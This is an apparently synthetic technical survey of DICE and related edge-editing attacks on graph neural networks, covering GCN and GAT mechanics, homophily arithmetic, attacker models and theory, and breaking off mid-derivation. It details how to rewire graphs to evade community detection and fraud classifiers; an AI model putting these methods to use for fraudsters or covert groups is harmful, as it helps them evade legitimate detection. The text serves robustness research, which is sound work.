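# Edge-editing attacks on graph neural networks: DICE, and how robust training methods compare

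## Node classification on graphs and the edge edits an attacker may make

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network for data made up of linked items, such as papers linked by citations, users linked by follows, or accounts linked by payments. The items are the nodes of a graph and the links are its edges. The network computes a representation of each node from that node's features and those of its neighbours, the nodes it shares an edge with. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) lists recommendation, drug discovery, traffic forecasting and fraud detection among the uses of GNNs.

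A graph neural network's prediction for a node depends partly on the node's neighbours, so an attacker who can add or remove edges can change that prediction without changing the node's own features. One of the simplest such attacks is DICE ("disconnect internally, connect externally"), which randomly deletes edges between nodes of the same class and adds edges between nodes of different classes. Researchers study how far a network's accuracy falls as the number of edits grows, and whether a different training method can limit the fall.

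### The task and the two networks

In node classification, some nodes of a graph carry a class label and the model infers the labels of the rest. The data consist of an adjacency matrix $A$, with $A_{ij}=1$ if nodes $i$ and $j$ share an edge and 0 otherwise, and a matrix $X$ with one row of features per node. For example, Cora is a citation network of 2,708 documents. Each edge is a citation, the features record which of 1,433 words a document contains, and the label is one of seven topics. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) ignored the direction of the citations, which makes $A$ symmetric, and trained their model on only 20 labels per class.

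Their model, the graph convolutional network (GCN), stacks layers of the form

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\,\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right).$$

Here $H^{(l)}$ holds the node representations at layer $l$, starting from $H^{(0)}=X$. The matrix $\tilde A = A + I$ is the adjacency matrix with a self-loop on every node, so each node counts as its own neighbour. $\tilde D$ is the diagonal matrix of the resulting degrees $\tilde d_i$, $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix of learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. For each node $i$, the layer multiplies the representation of each neighbour $j$ by $W^{(l)}$, scales it by $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_i \tilde d_j}$, and sums the results. Training changes $W^{(l)}$ but not the scaling factors, which depend only on the degrees.

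A four-node graph shows the step. Papers 1, 2 and 3 share a topic and have the single feature value +1; paper 4 has another topic and the value −1. The edges are 1–2, 1–3, 2–3 and 3–4. With self-loops the degrees are 3, 3, 4 and 2. Setting $W$ to 1 and leaving out $\sigma$, the new value of paper 1 is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{3\cdot3}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3\cdot3}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3\cdot4}} = 0.333+0.333+0.289 = 0.955.$$

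The weights do not add up to exactly one, so "averaging" is slightly imprecise. Suppose an attacker adds the edge 1–4. The degrees of papers 1 and 4 rise to 4 and 3, and the value of paper 1 becomes 0.250 + 0.289 + 0.250 − 0.289 = 0.500. If the attacker also deletes 1–2, the value becomes 0.333 + 0.289 − 0.333 = 0.289. The two edits move the value of paper 1 most of the way to zero, the midpoint between the two topics.

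Kipf and Welling normally use two layers, so a prediction depends on everything within two steps of the node. An attacker can therefore change a node's prediction by editing edges elsewhere in its neighbourhood, even if none of the node's own edges change, as Zügner and Günnemann (2019) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*.

The graph attention network (GAT) replaces the fixed weights with learned ones. Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, first compute a score for each neighbour $j$ of node $i$ and then turn the scores into weights that sum to one:

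$$e_{ij} = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}\left(a^{T}[W h_i \,\Vert\, W h_j]\right),\qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{k}\exp(e_{ik})},\qquad h_i' = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j}\alpha_{ij} W h_j\Big).$$

The sums run over $i$ and its neighbours. The symbol $\Vert$ joins two vectors end to end, $a$ is a learned vector, and LeakyReLU is a variant of ReLU that shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. The first layer of the Cora model runs eight of these attention mechanisms in parallel and joins their outputs.

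Suppose the attacker has added edge 1–4 to the small graph but has not yet deleted any edges. If all four scores are equal, each neighbour gets a weight of one quarter and paper 1 again ends up at 0.500. If the score of paper 4 is two points lower than the others, its weight drops to 0.043 and paper 1 ends up at 0.914. Attention can therefore, in principle, reduce the effect of a bad edge. But ordinary training contains no hostile edges, and nothing guarantees that an unwanted neighbour will get a low score. Its weight also never reaches exactly zero.

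### Why agreement between neighbours helps

Averaging over neighbours is useful when neighbours tend to be alike. The standard measure is edge homophily, which *Revisiting Graph Homophily Measures* (2024) defines as the fraction of edges that join two nodes of the same class:

$$h = \frac{|\{\{u,v\}\in E : y_u = y_v\}|}{|E|},$$

where $E$ is the set of edges and $y_u$ the class of node $u$. The four-paper graph starts at $h = 3/4$ and stands at $2/4$ after the two edits.

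The words in one document are noisy evidence of its topic. If most of the documents it cites share that topic, averaging over all of them reduces the noise and moves documents on the same topic closer together, so a classifier needs fewer labelled examples. Veličković and colleagues provide a rough measure of the benefit by including a plain neural network that uses the features but not the edges. It reaches 55.1% accuracy on Cora, against 81.5% for the GCN and 83.0% for GAT. On Citeseer, another citation network, the three figures are 46.5%, 70.3% and 72.5%. On PubMed they are 71.4%, 79.0% and 79.0%, so the edges add less than eight points there. An attacker can reduce accuracy by more than these gaps. Zügner and Günnemann report attacks that make a GNN perform worse than a simple baseline that ignores the edges.

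Homophily needs some care when one compares datasets. Platonov, Babenko and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Graph Datasets for Node Classification*, show that $h$ depends on how many classes there are and how evenly the nodes fall into them. If every node has exactly one neighbour in each of $C$ classes, the edges say nothing about class, yet $h$ equals $1/C$: one half with two classes and one fortieth with forty. Their remedy is adjusted homophily, which subtracts the value expected by chance and rescales:

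$$h_{adj} = \frac{h-\sum_k \bar p(k)^2}{1-\sum_k \bar p(k)^2},$$

with $\bar p(k)$ the share of all edge endpoints that lie in class $k$. The correction can be drastic. A two-class dataset called "questions" has $h = 0.84$ and $h_{adj} = 0.02$.

Homophily is not strictly necessary either. A graph in which class 1 links only to class 4, and class 2 only to class 3, has no same-class edges, but a neighbour's class still reveals the node's own. Platonov and colleagues measure this with label informativeness, the share of the uncertainty about a node's class that knowing one neighbour's class removes. They trained networks on synthetic graphs covering 208 combinations of homophily and informativeness. The rank correlation between GCN accuracy and informativeness was 0.76, against 0.19 for adjusted homophily; for GAT the figures were 0.77 and 0.17. These networks therefore need informative neighbours,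 and on the citation graphs that dominate this literature, neighbours are informative because they mostly share a class.

### The recurring datasets

Seven graphs come up again and again in work on edge edits.

| Dataset | Nodes | Edges | Classes | Homophily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,278 | 7 | 0.81 |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 4,552 | 6 | 0.74 |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,324 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Polblogs | 1,222 | 16,716 | 2 | 0.91 |
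| WikiCS | 11,701 | 216,123 | 10 | 0.65 (node average) |
| Flickr | 89,250 | 449,878 | 7 | 0.32 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 169,343 | 1,157,799 | 40 | 0.65 |

Cora, Citeseer, PubMed and ogbn-arxiv are citation networks, and Flickr is a graph of images classified by type. The figures for these five come from Platonov and colleagues. Polblogs links political blogs and has no node features, so a neural network has only the edges to learn from. Its row comes from the benchmark *GSLB* (2023). WikiCS consists of Wikipedia articles on computer science joined by hyperlinks, and its counts come from *Wiki-CS* (Mernyei and Cangea, 2020), which introduced the dataset. Its homophily figure comes from *Convex-Concave Quadratic Spectral Filtering for Graph Neural Networks* (Yan, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which uses node homophily, the share of each node's neighbours that belong to its class, averaged over all nodes.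 For the five graphs that Platonov and colleagues measured both ways, the two versions differ by at most 0.02.

Unlike the other graphs, Flickr has edges that carry almost no information about class for an attacker to destroy. Its adjusted homophily is 0.09 and its label informativeness is 0.01. In Cora, Citeseer and PubMed, Mernyei and Cangea found that almost two-thirds of the nodes have neighbours of their own class only, so a single cross-class edge would give most nodes their first neighbour from another class. WikiCS has more mixed neighbourhoods and is far denser, with about 37 neighbours per node compared with about four in Cora.

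### The choices that define an attack

A figure for accuracy "under attack" means little unless the reader knows when the attacker acts, what they target, what they know and how many edits they may make.

Timing separates evasion from poisoning. In an evasion attack the model trains on the clean graph, its weights stay fixed, and the attacker edits the graph on which it then predicts. In a poisoning attack the edits come first and the model learns from the edited graph. Zügner and Günnemann write poisoning as one optimisation problem inside another:

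$$\min_{\hat G}\ \mathcal L_{atk}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\hat G)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal L_{train}\big(f_\theta(\hat G)\big).$$

In a poisoning attack, the attacker picks an edited graph $\hat G$ that makes the attack loss $\mathcal L_{atk}$ low (many wrong predictions), knowing that the defender will fit the weights $\theta$ to that same $\hat G$. In an evasion attack, the defender fits the weights to the clean graph, so $\theta^*$ does not depend on the edits and the search is much easier. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) test the same edits both ways in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*. They first run the trained model on the edited graph, then retrain it on that graph and run it again.

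How well poisoning and evasion fit the task depends on whether the setting is transductive or inductive. In the transductive setting, the test nodes are already in the graph during training, with their features and edges, and only their labels are missing. In the usual experiments on Cora, 140 nodes have labels for training, 500 serve for validation and 1,000 for testing, all in one graph. In the inductive setting, the test nodes first appear after training. Veličković and colleagues, for example, use a set of 24 protein-interaction graphs, train on 20 of them and test on two that the model has never processed. Poisoning fits the transductive setting naturally. Evasion fits it less well, because the defender trained on a clean copy of the graph that the attacker later edits, and could in principle go back to that copy. In an inductive evasion test, the defender has no earlier clean copy of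 the new nodes and their edges.

An attacker may want one particular node misclassified, say a fraudulent account, or may want to lower accuracy across the whole graph. Results for one goal cannot be converted into results for the other. The success of a targeted attack with a single edit depends heavily on which node it targets. Ngo and colleagues observe that nodes with many neighbours resist better, so they include ten high-degree nodes among the 50 targets in each experiment. The GCN weights may explain this resistance, since the weight of one added neighbour, $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_i\tilde d_j}$, shrinks as the target's degree $\tilde d_i$ grows. Most studies use DICE to lower accuracy across the whole graph.

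Ngo and colleagues distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and the labels, a black-box attacker has neither, and a grey-box attacker has the training data and labels but not the model. A grey-box attacker can train a stand-in model, called a surrogate, and choose edits that damage it in the hope that they also damage the real one. Zügner and Günnemann do this with a simplified two-layer GCN that has no nonlinearity between its layers. DICE doesn't fit neatly into any of these levels because it needs labels but no model. Which labels the attacker has also matters. A researcher running an experiment knows the true class of every node and can give all of them to the attack, but Zügner and Günnemann give their attacker only the training labels and let it predict the others.

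The attacker's budget is either a count $\Delta$, the largest number of edges the attacker may add or delete, or a perturbation rate $p$, the number of edits divided by the number of edges in the clean graph. Targeted attacks normally use a count and whole-graph attacks a rate. For instance, Yan and colleagues run DICE on WikiCS at 1%, 5% and 10%. On Cora, $p$ = 5% allows 264 edits. The attacker chooses them from about 3.67 million pairs of nodes, of which 5,278 are existing edges and the rest are possible additions, so trying every combination is infeasible.

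The number of edits allowed at a given rate $p$ depends on how edges are counted. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) lists 2,315,598 edges for ogbn-arxiv, exactly twice the figure in the table, which is consistent with counting each edge once in each direction. A 5% rate then allows about 115,800 edits instead of 57,900. Comparing two papers at the same $p$ therefore requires first checking that they count edges the same way.

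Some studies also restrict which edits an attacker may make. Zügner and Günnemann forbid any edit that leaves a node without neighbours, and they keep the degree distribution close to the original because they reason that an operator would notice a large change.

### Who could make such edits

The formal attacker can add or delete an edge between any two nodes in the graph, but few real attackers can. Someone who runs fake accounts on a social platform can make them follow one another and follow strangers. A website owner can buy links from other sites, and a money launderer can stage payments between accounts he controls. These attackers can add an edge only if they, or someone they pay, control at least one of its ends. Deleting edges is harder. A user can unfollow an account but cannot end a friendship between two other people, and nobody outside a bank can remove a payment from its records.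 An author can choose what to cite in a new paper but cannot remove citations from papers that others have published.

The outsider's edits therefore look like the "connect externally" half of DICE, concentrated around a few nodes. Full DICE, with deletions spread over the entire graph, would require a break-in or an insider with write access to the database. In some applications, edge edits hardly make sense as an attack, because chemistry determines the bonds of a molecule and the lines of a power grid are physical objects, though someone might still falsify the file that describes them.

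An outsider also rarely has the class labels, or even a copy of the whole graph. Experiments that grant all of this are best read as stress tests, because they let the attacker change more of the graph than most outsiders could. They may still be too mild, because DICE picks its edges at random, while a fraudster limited to a few edits would choose them deliberately.

Fraud detection gives attackers the clearest motive to cheat, but the benchmarks represent it poorly. Platonov and colleagues cite fraudsters, who rarely connect to other fraudsters, as an example of the opposite of homophily. Edges between classes are normal in such a graph, so we can't assume that accuracy figures from Cora apply to it without further evidence.

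## The DICE heuristic: where it came from and what its variants do

Waniek, Michalak and colleagues introduced DICE in *Hiding Individuals and Communities in a Social Network* (2016), which appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2018. They studied how a group could change its own connections so that network-analysis software would overlook it. They wanted to help ordinary users and oppressed activists protect their privacy, and to help security agencies understand how terrorists might escape detection. Machine-learning researchers later adopted the method as an attack on node classification, in which an attacker edits the graph to make a model misclassify nodes.

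### A way for a group to hide

The software in question performs community detection. It uses the links of a network to split the nodes into groups that have many links inside them and few between them. A group that wants to escape it picks a budget of $b$ edits and takes two steps:

1. Remove $d$ links between members, where $d$ is at most $b$.
2. Add $b-d$ links between members and outsiders.

On Facebook, the first step means unfriending other members and the second means sending friend requests to strangers, classmates or neighbours. In their experiments, Waniek and colleagues picked the links uniformly at random.

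The two steps work against modularity, a score that many detection algorithms try to maximise. Manatova, Moriano and Camp (2026), in *Community Concealment from Graph Neural Networks*, write it as

$$Q=\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\Big(A_{ij}-\frac{k_ik_j}{2m}\Big)\,\delta(c_i,c_j),$$

where $m$ is the number of edges, $k_i$ is the degree of node $i$, and $\delta(c_i,c_j)$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ are in the same community and 0 otherwise. The fraction $k_ik_j/2m$ is the number of links one would expect between $i$ and $j$ if links fell at random. A community with $L$ internal links and total degree $K$ therefore contributes $L/m-(K/2m)^2$ to the score. Suppose a network has 100 links, and a community in it has 20 internal links and 10 links to outsiders. Its total degree is 50 and it contributes 0.2 − 0.0625 = 0.138. Five deletions and five additions leave 15 links of each kind, and the contribution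 falls to 0.099. An algorithm now gains less by keeping the group together, so it is more likely to scatter the members over other communities.

Waniek and colleagues tested DICE against seven community detection algorithms, using networks that included three terrorist networks, fragments of Facebook, Twitter and Google+, and randomly generated graphs. In each test they hid a community that the algorithm had already found, so the group started out fully exposed. They scored concealment by how widely the algorithm then spread the members over different communities and how many outsiders it placed alongside them. DICE's success varied with the algorithm, and Infomap was the hardest to evade. The choice of $d$ made little difference. This matters to the group because its internal links are real relationships that it may want to keep, while each new external link needs an outsider's consent.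 In *Supplementary Materials for Hiding Individuals and Communities in a Social Network*, Waniek, Michalak and colleagues extended the tests to 24 networks and to an algorithm from UCINET, a commercial forensic tool. They also point out that finding the best edits would require knowing which algorithm the other side runs, whereas DICE is not designed for any particular algorithm.

Later heuristics choose links more carefully than DICE, which picks them at random. In *CRIME*, Saha and Dutta (2026) remove the internal links with the highest edge betweenness, meaning those that the largest number of shortest paths pass through, and add links to outsiders with low betweenness. They report an improvement over DICE of up to 99.8%, which is the drop in one centrality score, from 0.03 to 0.00006, on the network behind the 2004 Madrid bombings. Centrality measures how prominent nodes are, so the figure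 doesn't directly show that a detection algorithm would miss the group.

Manatova and colleagues consider an opponent who detects communities with a GNN, which can still group a community's members by their features after they have rewired their links. Their method, FCom-DICE, uses features to choose which edges to change and also edits some features. It consistently beat plain DICE at equal budgets on synthetic graphs and on Facebook, Wikipedia and Bitcoin data. The gains were largest for communities with few outside links and distinctive features. Part of the advantage may come from editing features, which plain DICE never does.

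### From communities to classes

By 2019 Zügner and Günnemann were using DICE as a baseline, a simple method that a new attack should beat. Their version uses class labels in place of the community and can edit edges anywhere in the graph, not just around one group.

A class need not be a community, meaning a densely linked region, but the two overlap on Cora because most edges there join papers on the same topic. The original DICE needs no special information because members of a group know who belongs to it, but the class version needs the label of every node, which the classifier is supposed to predict. Zügner and Günnemann acknowledge that their DICE baseline uses all the true labels, including those of the test nodes, and so uses more information than the attacks they compare it with.

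The whole-graph procedure is short:

1. Multiply the perturbation rate $p$ by the number of edges to get the number of edits.
2. For each edit, decide at random whether to delete or to add an edge.
3. To delete, draw an existing edge at random. Remove it if its two nodes share a class, and otherwise draw again.
4. To add, draw two unconnected nodes at random. Join them if their classes differ, and otherwise draw again.
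5. Continue until the budget is spent, without editing the same pair twice.

Many researchers take DICE from a shared library instead of writing it themselves. For example, *Everything Perturbed All at Once*, a 2023 attack paper, uses the code in DeepRobust, a library of attacks and defences. The DeepRobust documentation quotes Zügner and Günnemann's description of DICE. The function takes the adjacency matrix, the labels and the number of edits, and users can leave the model argument empty.

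Small differences in the code can still affect which edges are deleted. GreatX, another library, picks a node at random and then one of its neighbours. This selects an edge between nodes of degree $d_u$ and $d_v$ with probability proportional to $1/d_u+1/d_v$, so edges at nodes with few neighbours are more likely to be deleted. GreatX also skips any deletion that would leave a node with no neighbours.

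### Variants under one name

A more realistic attacker has labels for only some of the nodes. *Surrogate Representation Learning with Isometric Mapping for Gray-box Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2021) has its DICE baseline use the most confident predicted class for each unlabelled node. Prediction errors probably weaken the attack only slightly when it adds edges. Suppose there are seven equally large classes and the model is right 81.5% of the time, as the GCN is on Cora, with errors that are independent and spread evenly. If the attacker joins random pairs of nodes with different predicted classes, only about 5.5% of the new edges will join nodes of the same class.

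The variants also differ in how they divide edits between deletions and additions. Waniek and colleagues let the user set the split, while Zügner and Günnemann choose at random whether each edit is a deletion or an addition, which gives a nearly even split over hundreds of edits. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) counts the edits DICE made on a version of Cora with 5,069 edges. At a rate of 5% it added 125 edges and deleted 128, and at 25% it added 625 and deleted 642. The total number of edges barely changed, so a defender who only counted edges would not notice the attack.

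The location of the edits can matter more than the split between deletions and additions. *Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) compares a version of DICE that spreads its edits across the whole of Cora with one that places 10% of them inside the training set and 90% next to it. At low edit rates, the two did similar damage. At a rate of 50%, the concentrated version produced a misclassification rate 56.05% higher. Both versions used the true labels, so the difference came from the location of the edits.

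Some researchers aim DICE at chosen nodes. Regol, Pal and Coates (2020), in *Node Copying for Protection Against Graph Neural Network Topology Attacks*, take a node with $d$ neighbours, remove $\beta d$ of its edges (rounded up) and connect it to the same number of nodes from other classes. The target keeps its degree, which makes the attack harder to spot. This version can delete any of the target's edges, while the whole-graph version deletes only edges between nodes of the same class. With $\beta=0.5$, a node with four neighbours of its own class ends up with two from its own class and two from other classes.

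A value of $\beta$ is not comparable with a perturbation rate. Regol and colleagues attack 50 nodes at a time. On Cora, where a node has about four neighbours, $\beta=0.5$ means roughly 200 edits, or a rate of about 4%. But each target loses half of its original neighbours, far more than a typical node loses when DICE spreads 200 edits over the whole graph. *GraphAttacker* (2021) uses another per-node rule, which deletes $b$ of the target's $M$ links and adds $M-b$ links to nodes of other classes. The total is $M$ edits, and the target's degree stays the same only if $b$ is half of $M$.

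The naming is also inconsistent. *Generation is better than Modification* (2024), a paper on finding anomalous nodes, describes a "heterophily attack" that removes edges between nodes carrying an attack label and adds edges from them to the rest of the graph. This is DICE under another name, and it is closer to Waniek and colleagues' original than most attacks called DICE. *DeepRobust* (2020), the paper that introduced the library, spells out the acronym as "delete internally, connect externally" and calls the attack white-box. *Uncertainty-Matching Graph Neural Networks to Defend Against Poisoning Attacks* (2020) calls the same procedure grey-box because the attacker has the labels but not the model's parameters.

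*If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) contains a more serious mismatch. Its "DICE" adds or removes edges while keeping the graph connected, then uses the gradient of the network's loss to adjust the edits, seeking the smallest change that misleads the model. The description does not mention classes. Unlike the original DICE, such an attack needs access to a model and chooses its edits by their effect, so accuracy figures for the two are not directly comparable.

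### What the edits do to homophily

Counting edges shows how DICE affects edge homophily $h$. In a graph with 100 edges, 80 of which join nodes of the same class, $h$ is 0.80. With 20 edits, $h$ falls to 0.67 if all are additions (80 same-class edges out of 120), 0.75 if all are deletions (60 out of 80), and 0.70 if there are ten of each (70 out of 100).

In general, let $s$ be the share of the edits that are deletions. Each deletion removes one same-class edge, and each addition creates one cross-class edge. With $|E|$ edges at the start, the number of same-class edges falls from $h|E|$ by $sp|E|$, and the total changes by $(1-2s)p|E|$. The new homophily is

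$$h'=\frac{h-sp}{1+(1-2s)p}.$$

An even split gives $h-p/2$, deletions alone give $(h-p)/(1-p)$, and additions alone give $h/(1+p)$. *What Does the Gradient Tell When Attacking the Graph Structure* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) also includes the formula for additions.

| Starting homophily | Perturbation rate | Additions only | Half and half | Deletions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5% | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
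| 0.80 | 10% | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 0.80 | 20% | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 0.32 | 20% | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.15 |

On a graph with a homophily of 0.80, additions lower homophily the most. A deletion removes a same-class edge but also reduces the total number of edges, which partly offsets the drop. In the last row, which starts from the homophily of Flickr, deletions lower it the most. The order switches at $h=(1+p)/2$, which is 0.60 at a rate of 20%. At that point, every split between additions and deletions gives the same result.

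The same holds for a single node. Liu and colleagues consider a node whose predicted class is the majority class of its neighbours, and whose confidence is that class's share of the neighbours. If three neighbours are from class 1 and one is from class 2, the confidence is 3/4. Adding a class 2 neighbour lowers it to 3/5, while deleting a class 1 neighbour lowers it only to 2/3. An attacker free to choose either edit should therefore mostly add edges on a homophilous graph, as stronger attacks do. On the same version of Cora, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* reports 981 additions and 287 deletions at a 25% perturbation rate for Metattack, the gradient-based attack by Zügner and Günnemann. About half of DICE's edits are deletions, the less effective kind.

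An experiment with node embeddings, which represent each node's position in the graph as a list of numbers, partly supports the arithmetic. *A Systematic Evaluation of Node Embedding Robustness* (2022) finds that, with a 20% budget, adding edges reduces classification performance on Citeseer more than deleting them does. But rewiring, which combines a deletion with an addition, reduces it more than either alone, and a count of same-class edges does not predict that for graphs this homophilous.

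Homophily also does not capture which particular edges the attacker picks. On Cora-ML, a related citation graph, about 87% of Metattack's edits add an edge between classes or delete one within a class, so DICE could have made them too. Yet Metattack is a much stronger attack, and Zügner and Günnemann conclude that favoring such edits cannot by itself explain the damage.

### What DICE needs, and where it does little harm

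DICE needs only the node labels and the list of edges, not node features, a trained model or gradients. It also takes little compute. With seven equally large classes, six out of seven random pairs of nodes belong to different classes, so most draws succeed at the first attempt. A gradient-based attack on Cora has to score millions of node pairs before choosing an edit. Manatova and colleagues chose DICE as their baseline partly because it is simple, with a clear budget and no optimisation, so any gain over it must come from what a new method adds.

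The same calculation suggests that an attacker without labels can do almost as well when adding edges, if six out of seven random additions already cross a class boundary. Starting from a homophily of 0.80, random additions at a rate of 20% would lower it to about 0.69, compared with 0.67 for additions that always cross classes. With two equal classes, the gap is wider, at 0.75 against 0.67. Labels help more with deletions, because random deletions leave homophily unchanged on average. *A Systematic Evaluation of Node Embedding Robustness* reports that attacks with full knowledge of the labels were not significantly stronger than attacks based on node degree.

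DICE can help the classifier on graphs with low homophily. The same study ran it on two networks and classified the nodes with node2vec, an embedding method that learns from random walks and ignores node features. In a network of internet companies, where 70.9% of edges join companies of the same type, errors rose as the budget grew. In a university database, where students link to courses and tracks but never to one another, errors fell. That graph has no same-class edges to delete, so DICE could only add links between different types of node. According to the study, these links reinforce the graph's existing pattern. The result doesn't establish how often DICE would backfire, because it comes from one unusual graph and a method that is not a GNN.

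*Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?* (2021) found that adding cross-class edges in a fixed pattern, so that each class tends to link to particular other classes, first lowered GCN accuracy and then raised it to nearly 100%. By then, the edges had high label informativeness despite their low homophily. Accuracy followed the same V-shaped curve on Chameleon and Squirrel, whose homophily was very low from the start.

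DICE follows no such pattern. With many classes, it connects a node to a mixture of all the others, so a neighbour's class is little guide to the node's own. With two classes, every added edge leads to the one other class, so enough edits would make the edges informative again. On Polblogs, which has two classes and a homophily of 0.91, DICE lowers homophily to one half at a rate of 82%. If the classes are about equal in size, neighbours then carry almost no information about a node's class, and further edits start to restore it. Most experiments use much lower rates, though *Uncertainty-Matching Graph Neural Networks to Defend Against Poisoning Attacks* goes up to 100%.

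## Theory: why edges between classes mislead the network

The homophily arithmetic shows how DICE changes a graph, but not how many predictions go wrong as a result. To work that out, we need a model of the features as well as the edges, and a very small one is enough.

### A two-class graph worked through

Suppose a graph has two classes of equal size, and each node has a single number as its feature. The features are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, around a mean of $+\mu$ in the first class and $-\mu$ in the second. Two nodes of the same class share an edge with one probability, and two nodes of different classes with a lower one. This is the contextual stochastic block model, and most of the results below use some version of it.

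Take a node of the first class with $d$ neighbours, a share $h$ of them from its own class. A bare-bones GCN averages the neighbours' features and predicts the first class if the average is positive. The average has mean $h\mu-(1-h)\mu=(2h-1)\mu$. Its variance is $\sigma^2/d$, because independent noise partly cancels. The chance of a correct prediction is therefore

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{(2h-1)\,\mu\sqrt d}{\sigma}\right)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{a-b}{\sqrt{a+b}}\cdot\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

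where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of neighbours from the node's own class and from the other class.

Suppose $\mu=\sigma$ and the node has five neighbours, four of them from its own class. The table shows the classification accuracy for this node before and after a few edits.

| Edits | Own class | Other class | Accuracy |
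|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 | 91% |
| Delete one | 3 | 1 | 84% |
| Add one | 4 | 2 | 79% |
| Delete two | 2 | 1 | 72% |
| Delete one, add one | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| Add two | 4 | 3 | 65% |

A classifier that used only the node's own feature would be right $\Phi(1)=84\%$ of the time. Using the clean edges as well raises accuracy by seven points. Each DICE edit lowers $a-b$ by one, and any two edits bring accuracy below 84%. Additions lower accuracy slightly more than deletions, as the homophily arithmetic predicts.

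In this model, a real GCN's self-loop acts like a neighbour of the node's own class that the attacker cannot delete. The self-loop raises accuracy to 95% on the clean graph and to 79% after the attacker deletes one edge and adds one.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, prove more general versions of these points. They study a trained two-layer network without nonlinearities, on a graph where every node has the same mix of neighbours, and let the attacker make one edit. If the graph is homophilous, only an edit that lowers homophily can increase the attacker's loss, and edits to the target's own edges increase it more than edits further away. An edit also does less harm if the network gives a node's own features more weight than the self-loop does. However, they add that many edits that lower homophily do little harm.

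At low homophily, the result depends on degree. With two classes and four neighbours per node, the formula gives a threshold of $h=0.25$. Below it, the harmful edits raise homophily, so DICE, which lowers it, would be the wrong attack.

### Which nodes fail first

The chance of classifying the example node correctly falls to 50% once $a=b$, which takes three edits. A node with 20 neighbours and the same homophily starts at 99.6%, is still at 98.4% after two additions, and needs twelve edits to reach 50%. A node with a single neighbour of its own class starts at 84%, and one added edge takes it to 50%. In general, the attacker needs $(2h-1)d$ edits, so the number of edits grows in proportion to the node's degree.

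DICE makes this worse for nodes with few neighbours. It draws the two ends of each new edge at random, so each node gains the same number of neighbours on average, whether it starts with one or fifty. On Cora, a perturbation rate of 20% means about 528 additions, or 0.39 new neighbours per node. That is 39% of the existing neighbourhood for a paper with one citation link, but less than 1% for a paper with fifty. Deletions affect nodes more evenly, because a node with more same-class edges loses more of them. Most nodes in Cora have few neighbours, so most are vulnerable to the additions.

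### What attention can and cannot change

In the four-paper graph, a score two points lower removed most of the effect of one bad edge. Suppose a node has five original neighbours with equal scores, and every added neighbour scores two points lower. Each added neighbour then has $e^{-2}=0.135$ times the weight of an original one, so two of them take 5% of the total weight, against 29% under plain averaging. But the weights sum to one, so every added neighbour still reduces the weight of the original ones. It would take 37 added neighbours to reach half of the total, compared with five under plain averaging. Attention therefore makes the attacker add about seven times as many neighbours in this example, but it doesn't rule out the attack. It also cannot restore a neighbour that the attacker has deleted.

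The two-point gap is an assumption, and whether a network can achieve it depends on the features. *Graph Attention Retrospective* (Fountoulakis, Levi and colleagues, 2022) analyses attention on the two-class model. Some attention function separates same-class edges from cross-class edges with high probability if the class means are far apart compared with the noise, but none does if the means are close together. The example shows why, since a rule that favours similar neighbours will favour the wrong class at the 16% of nodes whose feature is on the wrong side of zero.

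*Graph Attention is Not Always Beneficial* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) works out when attention beats plain averaging. It compares feature noise, $\sigma/\mu$, with structure noise, which for two equal classes is $1/(2h-1)$. Attention helps when the structure noise is larger and can hurt when the feature noise is larger. In the worked example, the feature noise is 1 and the structure noise is 1.67. One deletion and one addition raise the structure noise to 5, so DICE moves a graph towards the conditions where attention has the advantage.

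That is encouraging for GAT, but the benchmarks hardly meet the theorem's conditions. It describes very large graphs whose degrees grow at least as fast as $\log^2 n$, where $n$ is the number of nodes. For a graph of Cora's size, $\log^2 n$ is about 62, while the average degree is about four. Ma and colleagues also fix the attention rule by hand to suit the model, whereas a GAT must learn its rule from a clean graph. By contrast, an experiment in *Informed, but Not Always Improved* (2025) found that adding many edges between clusters sharply lowered the accuracy of both a GCN and GATv2, a later version of GAT, and that the GCN held up slightly better. Removing up to 30% of edges at random left both almost unchanged.

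### Bounds on how far the output moves

The example covers one node and one layer. Stability analysis is broader and examines how far a set of edge edits can move the network's output when the trained weights stay fixed. Earlier work mostly studied this change for the worst possible features. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, instead average it over randomly drawn features.

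Let $F$ be the matrix with which a layer mixes the nodes' features, and $F'$ the same matrix after the edits. Let $K$ be the matrix whose entry $K_{uv}$ is the expected product of the features of nodes $u$ and $v$. For a single layer without a nonlinearity, the expected squared change in the output is exactly

$$\mathbb E\,\|(F-F')x\|^2=\mathrm{tr}\big((F-F')\,K\,(F-F')^{T}\big).$$

If the layer simply sums the neighbours' features, so that $F=A$, this splits into two parts:

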